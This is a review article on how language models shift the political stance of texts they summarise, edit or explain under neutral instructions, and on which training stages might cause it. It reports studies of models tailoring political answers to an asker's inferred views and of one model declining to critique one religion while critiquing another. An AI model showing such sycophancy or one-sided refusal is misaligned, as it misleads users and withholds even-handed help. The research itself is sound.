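# How training choices shift the stance of language models told to be neutral

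## What is directional drift, and at which stages of training can it enter?

Directional drift is an average change in texts towards one side of a contested question when a language model rewrites or summarises them under instructions to take no position. People who use a model to summarise articles, correct essays or explain disputes neutrally don't want its opinion, but the output can still lean. Developers train a model in several stages, each with different data chosen by different people, and drift could enter at any of them.

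### How a summary leans without stating an opinion

Suppose a newspaper asks a model for a three-sentence summary of a parliamentary debate on a bill to cut work visas. Supporters of the bill said that builders' wages had stagnated and that rents had risen fastest where most migrants settled. Opponents said that hospitals relied on foreign nurses and that farms would lose their harvest crews. The model can call the bill "a crackdown on foreign workers" or "tighter visa rules". It can mention the nurses and the harvest but leave out the rents. Or it can include all four arguments and end with the hospitals, which gives the opponents the last word. Every version would be accurate, and none would state a view on immigration.

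Communication researchers call this framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) shows two one-sentence summaries of the same BBC article. The human version reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. In the machine's version, the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Both are compatible with the facts, so the usual accuracy checks would not distinguish them. A small change can also make information political. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plain description of a country's tax system, which becomes political once it focuses on the system's inefficiencies.

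Omission can also shift a text's stance. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P^3SUM*, gave several summarisers a centrist article about the divided country awaiting President Biden. One summary kept only the obstacles, such as a conservative Supreme Court and hostile Trump supporters, and a classifier scored it as left. Another kept only the jobs ahead (the pandemic, the economy, the climate) and was scored as right. The second label is hard to believe on a plain reading, and stance scores depend on the classifier's accuracy.

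*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that a passage's position in the source also affects whether the summary features it. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) lists document position among the biases that may harm summaries of political opinion pieces. Both papers tested models that are now old. Copy-editing can also distort a text, though it should leave less room for this than summarizing does. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) shows a grammar edit that reversed a student's reasoning about self-driving cars. The student's draft said the perks did not outweigh the cons, but the edited text said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

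### Stance, drift and compression

The stance of a text is its position on a contested question: support, neutral or oppose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", where answering yes opposes immigration. The answer to a factual question, such as what the current immigration rate is, carries no stance in this sense.

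To average stances, researchers turn them into numbers between -1 and +1. On a left–right scale, -1 is the left end and +1 is the right. The same numbers can measure different things in different studies. Liu and colleagues give each text a score of -1, 0 or +1. Ceron and colleagues score a model by how consistently it agrees or disagrees with a policy across many rewordings, so a model that flips between yes and no can score zero.

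Directional drift is then the mean, over a balanced set of sources, of

output stance − source stance.

For example, a model might summarise equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, with average stances of -0.6 and +0.6. If the summaries of the left articles average -0.5 and those of the right articles +0.3, the left group has moved by +0.1 and the right group by -0.3. The mean shift is -0.1, a leftward drift of 0.1.

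Both groups have also moved towards the middle, by 0.1 and 0.3, and the average of these movements, 0.2, is the compression. Compression alone would have put the summaries at -0.4 and +0.4, and a further shift of 0.1 to the left gives the observed scores of -0.5 and +0.3.

Compression can look like drift if the set of articles is unbalanced. With three right-leaning articles for every left-leaning one, compression of 0.2 with no drift gives a mean change of (0.2 − 0.6) / 4 = −0.1, the same as the real drift in the example above. Measuring drift also requires the sign of each change. Liu and colleagues report a "stance distance", which averages the size of each change and ignores its direction. The distance is 0.2 in the worked example, but it would also be 0.2 for pure compression of 0.2 or a uniform shift of 0.2 to the left. To measure direction, they separately subtract the frequency of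 left-leaning summaries from that of right-leaning ones when the source articles are centrist.

Random error is the other thing to rule out. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, had four models answer questions from news articles and collected the sentences that the article did not support. About 43% of these sentences leaned the opposite way from their source, which noise alone could produce. But 63.2% of those from right-leaning articles leaned left, where even-handed error would give about half. (The comparison assumes that the classifier's own mistakes are even-handed too.)

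Compression can occur even when stances rarely switch sides. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for news summaries with a left or right slant. Summaries that missed their target mostly landed in the centre and rarely on the opposite side, a pattern they call "center-collapse". Because the prompts asked for a slant, the result is more about what the models can be steered to write than what they do in a neutral task. Compression is also a problem in neutral tasks, because it removes the writer's argument.

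### Neutral compared with what?

Each of these figures measures distance from a reference point. For summaries and copy-edits, the natural reference point is the source text, and Liu and colleagues argue that a good summary should preserve the author's perspective without toning it down. An explanation of a dispute has no single source, so it needs a different reference point. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit in which language models judged encyclopedia articles, gave the judges an explicit definition of neutrality because the concept "admits many interpretations".

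Four reference points are in common use: the source text, the midpoint between the parties, the spread of public opinion and the weight of evidence. They can differ widely. Suppose a user submits an opinion piece denying that the climate is warming, and the model returns a text that presents the matter as an open dispute. Suppose also that one party holds each view and that 70% of the public accepts the warming. On a scale from -1 ("the climate is warming") to +1 ("it is not"), the model's text sits at 0.

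| Reference point | Its stance here | Measured shift of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | +0.8 | -0.8 |
| Midpoint between the parties | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of public opinion | -0.4 | +0.4 |
| Weight of evidence | -1 | +1 |

The same text can be judged to have moved towards acceptance, stayed put, or moved towards denial. Attribution removes some of the conflict, because a summary that opens with "the author argues" can report the denial faithfully without asserting it. This helps only if the scorer notices the difference.

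Each reference point is open to objection. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) objects to the midpoint because moderate views are a political position like any other. It also warns of "both-sidesism", in which a text gives a weak claim equal standing with a strong one. On public opinion, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies which compare models with a spread of human answers, or with the zero of a political test, do not argue that either is neutral. Evidence settles only factual questions, such as whether climate change is occurring. Whether to favour a carbon tax also depends on values.

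For such value questions, Stray and colleagues propose a different test, in which people on each side of an issue rate their approval of an answer. The neutral answer is the one with the highest approval that both sides give equally. A refusal without slant can still fail this test, because both sides may find it useless. Across 20 contested US issues, answers with one short paragraph for each side came closest to this standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. The method needs a large panel of raters (theirs had 7,434 people), and it suits questions put to a chatbot better than edits of somebody else's text, where there is reason to preserve the author's own position.

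### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data along with its finished models, which many developers do not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from start to finish, so it is a convenient guide to the sequence of training stages.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model works through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, and learns to predict each next token. Almost nobody wrote this text with a model in mind, but engineers select it by removing duplicates, setting the proportions of the mix and repeating documents that score well for quality. The balance of what remains could introduce a slant. If most articles about visa limits call them a crackdown, the model becomes more likely to write "crackdown", even when summarising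 a source that avoided the word. A quality filter that favours one kind of publication could have the same effect without anyone intending it. The model this stage produces is called the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. In SFT, the model learns to imitate answers paired with requests. The answers may come from people, from logs of conversations with an earlier model, or from a model that generates them in bulk, and the developer decides which collections to use. These collections can be slanted even if nobody intended it. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular collections that were not built to teach values. In WildChat, which comes from real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the sampled examples on contested topics were neutral, while in Alpaca, a synthetic set, 67% supported the position in question.

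Example summaries can shift the stance of the articles they summarize. Liu and colleagues found that the reference summaries in two standard news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, changed the article's stance in 57% and 60.8% of cases respectively. By their classifier, 33.8% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries shifted left and 23.2% shifted right, while 52% of the XSum summaries shifted right and 8.8% shifted left. The size of XSum's rightward shift is somewhat doubtful, because its summaries are single sentences and give a classifier little text to judge. A model trained to imitate such summaries can learn the shift as well as how to summarize.

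Fine-tuning can change the opinions a model states. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a model chose the left-leaning of two options 70% of the time before fine-tuning. The rate was 42% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economic examples and 86% after fine-tuning on left-leaning ones. The model was forced to choose between two options, so these results don't show how far the same training would tilt a summary.

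The next stage is preference tuning, in which each request comes with two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and training moves the model towards the chosen kind. Raters or a judge model make the choice, while the developer picks the requests and writes the guidelines. A slant could enter if raters favour answers that agree with them, or if the chosen answers lean one way more often than the rejected ones. The value gap is the size of that difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers.

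Many developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to take in a request and an answer and return a single number. Training adjusts it until chosen answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. It can then score millions of new answers that no person has read, and the developer tunes the original language model to produce answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

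Developers build the scorer from a model that has already been through pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, one scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the other variants of "Love". One-word answers are very different from news summaries, but the finding means that a slant from pretraining can also reach the trained model through the scores. Olmo 3 goes through a round of reinforcement learning after preference tuning. For the version that answers without a written reasoning trace, this round uses mainly mathematics and code, so Ceron and colleagues left it out of their study of political content.

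Safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair risky requests with refusals or milder replies. Which requests count as risky depends on the company's definition of harm. Fisher and colleagues note that refusals that fall on only one side can bias a system as a whole, even though a refusal takes no position. A summary could be biased in a similar way if the model softens a quoted insult to migrants but leaves one to border guards intact. Kennedy and colleagues suggest cautious safety training as a possible reason for the pull to the centre, but this remains a conjecture because they compared finished models and did not vary the training of any.

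Developers often mix safety fine-tuning data into other training stages, so describing it last is only a convenience. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe, in which one safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs (roughly 1.5%). *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which studies safety measures applied during pretraining, reports that Tulu 3, another open collection of SFT examples, contains two safety sets. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put some ordinary instruction data into Olmo 3's "midtraining", a 100-billion-token phase that comes before SFT and counts as part of the base model. A comparison of Olmo 3 before and after SFT therefore measures the effect of the safety examples along with everything else in the mix, and a slant in its base model need not come from raw web text.

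## Do models told to be neutral shift the stance of what they write?

Language models shift the stance of texts they edit or summarise, and most of the measured shift is towards the middle. A consistent shift to one side appears in fewer tasks and differs between models. The evidence in this section concerns how models change texts and answers, not the opinions they state. It comes from finished models, so it can show that stance shifts but not which stage of training caused it.

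### Writing with a model's help

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available to use as they liked. A judge model then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 20% to 34% of essays.

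Participants chose how heavily to use the model. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as lightly influenced because they reported that the model had written less than 40% of their text, and the chat logs were consistent with this. Most of the others had let it write much more. People with no firm view about money may be most inclined to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral essay without it. The questionnaire before the trial covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not money, so nobody can compare a writer's initial view with the finished essay. Comparing all 55 with the 45 in the other group would avoid this problem, because participants were assigned to those groups at random, but the 68.9% figure does not come from that comparison.

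Taken at face value, the result shows compression toward neutral, but it doesn't establish drift toward one side, because the larger neutral share could come equally from both sides or mostly from one. The task also didn't call for neutrality, since participants had to answer a question and nobody told the model to avoid taking a position. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice. They were still about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone, so user dissatisfaction may not reliably reveal when a text has lost its argument.

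### Editing a finished text

The editing study by the same team avoids self-selection because it used existing essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote short opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They measured the changes with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, all in roughly the same direction, and into a region that contained no human essays.

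Embeddings reflect tone and vocabulary as well as stance, so a common shift in essays' embeddings doesn't by itself show directional drift in stance. The models changed both tone and vocabulary. When making general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while the students changed either by less than 5%. Losing "I" and gaining formal adjectives will move essays' embeddings in a similar direction whatever the essays argue.

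Abdulhai and colleagues say that the essays moved towards support for self-driving cars, but they show this with examples and do not count stances before and after editing. In one example, the draft gave both sides' arguments before supporting the cars, and GPT-5 mini removed the opponents' arguments. Positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, which could reflect greater enthusiasm or simply more emotive prose. The study therefore shows that editing changes meaning, but a general shift towards support for the cars remains a plausible guess.

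The finding that even "minimal" edits change the meaning needs correcting. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so a model that rewrote the essay was following instructions. The grammar prompt was limited to grammar, and the shifts were much smaller, about 0.04 to 0.05 on one embedding scale, against 0.23 to 0.35 for the "minimal" prompt. Some of the movement under the grammar prompt probably came from the expert's comments, which often called for changes of content. On a second embedding scale, Gemini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.012 without the comments and 0.033 with them. A plain request to correct the grammar seems fairly safe on average, although it also produced the garbled conclusion about perks and cons.

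Small edits can still matter a lot. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a study of how models rewrite research papers, gives the example of "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 fits the first version and contradicts the second. Changing "may persist" to "will persist" has a similar effect. In an article about a political dispute, such an edit would make one side's claim firmer while barely changing the article's embedding. Such edits would amount to drift if they happened to one side's claims more often than to the other's, which nobody can see from a single text.

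The clearest shift in Abdulhai and colleagues' data is toward higher peer-review scores, which is not a political shift. They took about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, each with one review that a detector classed as human and one that it classed as model-written. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The abstract calls the gap a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3. The model-written reviews also focused more on reproducibility and less on clarity. Reviewing requires judgement, so this is not a neutral task, and reviewers who break the rules by using a model may be more lenient to begin with.

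### Summaries of single news articles

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is the largest study of summaries. In February and March 2026, Xia, Batorski and colleagues opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and used the browsers' built-in summary function as a reader would. A judge model placed every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

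On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral one. This is mainly compression toward the center, slightly stronger for right-leaning articles. As a rough illustration, suppose each softened summary moved one point toward the center and the others didn't move. Over equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, compression would average about 0.31 points and leftward drift about 0.025, a twelfth as much.

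Nearly all of that drift comes from Edge, which softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome softened 28% and 30%, and Comet 19% and 21%, differences that could be due to chance. The companies do not publish the instructions behind their summary buttons, so Edge's behaviour could come from its prompt as easily as from its model's training.

The three browsers' results are more alike when measured by stance towards a party. They softened 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but 22.6% of articles hostile to them, and the gap appeared in every browser. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues think the gap may reflect how the source articles express their stances. Criticism of a politician is often the news itself, such as a conviction, so a summary has to include it, whereas praise may be in adjectives that a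 summary can drop. But that alone would also make the browsers soften praise of Democrats noticeably more often than criticism of them, which they didn't. The cause would have to be something particular to coverage of Republicans in 2024 and early 2025, when the articles appeared, perhaps Donald Trump's court cases.

Unlike the browser study, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) asked models to be neutral. It collected 1,018 events that left, right and centrist outlets had all covered, and asked four models to summarise the centrist report of each event in "a neutral and objective tone". It then used embeddings to test whether each summary was closer to the left or the right outlet's report.

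Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash sat to the right of the other three models and GPT-4o mini furthest to the left, but the gap between these two was only 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly from one another. Because the comparison is between models, it doesn't show whether Gemini's summaries lie to the right of the centrist reports or the other models' summaries lie to the left of them. Zhang and colleagues also report that better summaries lean one way and worse ones the other, but they contradict themselves about which lean which way, so this finding should not be used as evidence.

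Kennedy and colleagues, whose slanted prompts produced the "center-collapse" described earlier, also asked models for faithful summaries of 1,000 articles, divided evenly between left, centre and right. Grok 4 preserved the tone of its sources best, but its summaries got the same label as the source only 44% of the time. Calling everything centrist would score 33%. Much of the apparent loss of slant may come from the labelling and not the summaries, because when the nine models labelled full articles, the most accurate got just 48% right.

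The direction of the models' lean was easier to see when the prompts asked for a slant. GPT-5 wrote a left-leaning summary 89% of the time when asked for one, but a right-leaning summary only 61% of the time when asked. The other closed models showed the same imbalance, though it was smaller for Grok 4.

### Summaries that combine left and right sources

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested models for a built-in lean in how much room they give each side when merging several articles. They built a collection of 181 news events that left, centrist and right outlets had all covered. They gave 13 open models equal numbers of articles from each side, in random order, and asked for a comprehensive summary. The prompt did not mention neutrality. A classifier then estimated how much of each summary was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. An even-handed result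 would be about 33% for each.

Centrist content made up 4.1% to 22.3% of the output. The summaries were more partisan than the mix of input articles, which is the reverse of compression. The table gives the smallest and largest model of each family, with sizes in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
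| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 1B (Meta) | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Alibaba) | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Llama 3 leaned right at every size, and Gemma 3 did at every size except the smallest. Qwen2.5 leaned left in its smallest version, was close to even in the three middle ones and leaned right in the largest. Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content, which is evidence against the claim that language models always lean left.

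The shortfall in centrist content is uncertain because the expected 33% comes from ratings of the outlets, while the observed shares come from a classifier. A classifier that rarely labels anything centrist would produce a shortfall even if the summaries were perfect. Differences between models are safer to interpret because the same classifier scored them all. The right-leaning share of summaries was 26 percentage points higher for Gemma 3 27B than for Qwen2.5 1.5B, using the same balanced sources. Huang and colleagues also tried prompts meant to make the summaries fairer, and the results varied by model.

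### Answers to political questions

A model has more freedom when answering questions than when summarizing, even if it must answer from a given article. In Wang and colleagues' study of news-based answers, sentences the article did not support leaned left in all four models, by 64% to 70%. These sentences made up between 7.8% (GPT-4o mini) and 21.3% (DeepSeek 7B) of a model's output, so whole answers would drift much less.

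Wang and colleagues also measured how uncertain three of the models were about each next word. Unsupported sentences tended to appear where the probabilities were spread over many candidates. In some of these models, the added sentence was also more likely to lean left when uncertainty was higher. They think a model guesses when its output is no longer tied to the article, and that the guess reflects its training. All four models are small and now old, and a model that invents less has fewer chances to shift the stance in this way.

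OpenAI has tested ChatGPT on questions without a source text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic in five versions that run from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On the border with Mexico, for instance, the neutral version asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

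- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several deserve space
- refusing a political question without good reason

Answers to neutral and mildly slanted prompts were close to objective, while answers to charged prompts were moderately biased. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The scale is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The bias was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage or amplification of the user's slant.

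In all the models tested, charged liberal prompts moved the answers further from objectivity than charged conservative prompts did, but the direction of the shift still depended on who was asking.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. That figure is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI attributes it partly to how rarely people ask slanted political questions. It is therefore a poor guide to how often people who ask about immigration get biased answers.

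### Paired prompts

OpenAI's grader marks one answer at a time, so it can miss asymmetries that are visible only when two answers are compared. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a critique of Christianity and made the same request about Islam. For Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, from cover-ups of abuse to colonialism and political authoritarianism, and attributed them to the religion's institutions and teachings. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered criticism of narrower targets: the laws of some countries, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations of religious texts. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, but comparing them shows that the model applied different standards to the two religions.

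Their benchmark, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, repeats this comparison for 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. It uses five request templates, each in four versions (good, bad, right and wrong), for a total of 1,000 paired queries.

A judge model reads the two answers in a pair together and rates how differently they treat their subjects, using a list of 38 techniques, such as loaded words or caveats that protect only one side. Sentiment consistency is the average rating over all pairs, and 100% would mean the judge found no asymmetry in any pair. Helpfulness consistency averages separate ratings of how directly the model helped with each request. Despite the name, it does not compare the two sides, so a model that hedged equally on both would still score low.

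| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

All seven models, current in spring 2026, treated the paired subjects unevenly by this measure. But the scores, like Liu and colleagues' stance distance, do not measure direction, so the table cannot show that frontier models favour the left.

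Some of the unevenness may also be legitimate. The pairs include Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, and empathy and logic, and honest answers about the two items in a pair don't have to mirror each other. The prompts also ask for one-sided text ("Argue that…", "Don't hold back!"), so the benchmark measures how evenly a model takes sides, not whether it stays neutral.

These results conflict less with OpenAI's than they first appear to. Phan and colleagues also ran several of the models on a public set of paired requests from Anthropic, which checks only whether a model helps both sides comparably. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, and Grok 4.3 53%. So most of the models usually agree to help both sides, and the unevenness is in how they word that help. A grader given single answers to mostly ordinary questions would miss much of it.

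### Which tasks show a consistent direction?

On two neutral tasks, every system tested shifted in the same direction. In answers based on news articles, the unsupported sentences that models add lean left. Browser summaries weaken favourable treatment of Republicans more often than hostile treatment, although the source articles may explain part of that gap.

Summaries of single articles mostly show compression, though Edge is an exception. The explicitly neutral summaries differ so little between models that the direction hardly matters in practice. Heavy use of a chatbot for essays is also associated with compression, though self-selection may explain this. Summaries of mixed sources lean right in most of the open models and left in a few, with no sign of compression. There is good evidence that models change the meaning of text they edit, but the political direction of the change is not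 well documented. None of these studies measured translation.

A model's lean seems to show most when the source text constrains the model least, such as when it fills a gap in an article or writes a slanted text on request. If so, close copy-editing would be the safest of these tasks and freely explaining a dispute the riskiest, but no study has yet tested the same model on both and scored the results on the same scale.

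## How can a real shift be told from an artefact of the test?

A real shift should persist when the test changes in ways that ought not to matter, such as who seems to be asking, how the question is phrased and which model scores the answer. Measured political slant often changes a good deal under such checks, but models usually still lean somewhat left in the opinions they state. There is much less evidence on whether the same lean appears in neutral tasks.

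Researchers use five main instruments, and each has its own blind spot.

| Instrument | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The model rates its agreement with political statements | Whatever the model does when nobody asks for its opinion |
| Forced choice | The model must pick one of the listed options | Hedged or balanced answers |
| Free answer with a judge model | The model writes a normal answer and another model scores it | Slant that the judge shares |
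| Paired prompts | A grader compares the answers to two mirrored requests | Often the direction of the slant |
| Ratings by users | People compare answers and say which way they lean | Omissions that a reader can't see |

### Questionnaires

The usual questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements and four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores each respondent from -10 to +10 on two scales, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). Most chatbots score as left and libertarian.

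The website keeps its scoring formula secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. One statement, about restricting "predator multinationals", did not affect the score. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, and each carries so much weight that random answers would typically land about two points from the centre, so a single run can show a lean that the model does not have.

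When many runs are averaged with the options shuffled, random answers cancel out, so a model that ignores the statements looks moderate. Debevc and colleagues suspect this happened with the smallest models they tested, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises a similar doubt about base models, which often answer incoherently. Across 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format, most of the eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all changed the scores considerably.

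Even a change in score after training may not come from the political slant of the training text. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that fine-tuning on politically neutral text shifted scores no differently from fine-tuning on political text. A study that trains a model on partisan articles therefore needs a comparison model trained on neutral text or on the other side's articles. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* makes the second comparison. Left-coded examples deepened the model's left lean on the Political Compass Test, while right-coded ones erased or reversed it. General disruption from fine-tuning would not produce opposite shifts. A judge model can't explain the result either, because people wrote the questions and the scoring rules. Nor can a preference for the first option, because each question was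 asked with its options in both orders.

### The assumed asker

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this affects chatbots' answers to political questionnaires. In April 2026 they gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For the larger Pew set they had the answers of Democrats and Republicans, so they could check which party's answers each model's answers resembled more. The main comparison used the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

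The models first got the questions with no introduction, then with one sentence in front: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A third version had a progressive Democrat asking. In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, the models also had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Questions where the model was closer to Democrats | Guesses that the asker wanted the Democrats' answer |
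|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models went from siding mostly with Democrats to siding mostly with Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the rightward movement was eight times the leftward movement, measured by the distance between sets of answers. The ratio is closer to three to one when measured by the share of questions. Some asymmetry is unavoidable, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left.

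Their explanation is that models assume an anonymous asker wants a left-leaning answer, and give one. The guesses in the last column fit this, but a model that considered the Democrats' answer correct would probably also expect the asker to want it. A result in the supplement is also difficult to reconcile with their explanation. When the models described the anonymous asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and the average guess at this person's politics was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle.

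The added sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could read it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. A milder version, in which the asker worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, doesn't have this problem. It produced a weaker form of the same pattern, so at least part of the effect is accommodation.

The lean barely changed when Törnberg and Schimmel presented the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree, none of whom has evident politics. The largest change moved the models' answers 0.035 further from the Democrats' answers on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If accommodation explained the whole lean, the lean should have disappeared with these askers. This result is the best evidence that some of it doesn't depend on the asker, although a model might assume that an ordinary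 American wants a left-leaning answer too.

Averaging the answers to the two partisan askers gives a rough estimate of the lean that sycophancy doesn't explain. For every model, that average falls between 50% (no lean) and 68%, below the 70–77% in the standard test. Even if the unexplained lean were zero, people who never mention their politics would still get the left-leaning answers. In a neutral task, however, the source text may hint at the asker's politics. If a model assumed that someone pasting in a conservative column was conservative, sycophancy would lead it to preserve the column's stance, so a summary that drifts left is hard to explain as sycophancy.

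### Wording that changes the answer

Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that a model's answers to the Political Compass Test depend on how the prompt makes it choose an option. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, examined the grammar of the statements themselves. They rewrote 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in up to six ways. Two kinds of rewrite reversed the meaning, for instance by adding "not". The other four were meant to keep it. One switched between active and passive, two moved the emphasis ("It is the vaccination certificate that…" and "What the organizers…"), and one replaced a verb with a phrase such as "make a request". Four small open models rated their agreement with each version 30 times on a seven-point scale.

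Rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the ratings of Gemma 3 4B by about 0.6 to 1.2 points, while repeating the same prompt shifted them by only 0.2 to 0.4. Among pairs where the model had a clear view on both versions, Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself in 3.5% to 27%, depending on the type of rewrite, and the larger Qwen3 14B in 0% to 14.3%. Contradictions were most common when the rewrite reversed the meaning, as the models sometimes agreed with both a statement and its negation.

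Some of the movement is justified, because rewording a statement can change what it implies. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they shouldn't request something else, so a careful human might rate it differently too. The verb phrases, which change the emphasis least, had almost no effect. In most comparisons, the topic of a statement mattered more than its wording, so an average over many statements in varied wordings is much safer to rely on than any single answer.

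To trace the shift inside the models, Huang, Padó and Weeber copied internal activations from the run on the original statement into the run on the reworded one. Copying the output of the middle-to-late layers, just before the answer, often restored the original rating. The shift can therefore be undone at these layers, though it may start elsewhere. The same layers mattered whether the rewording kept the meaning or reversed it, so this method can't yet distinguish an artefact from a proper response to a different statement.

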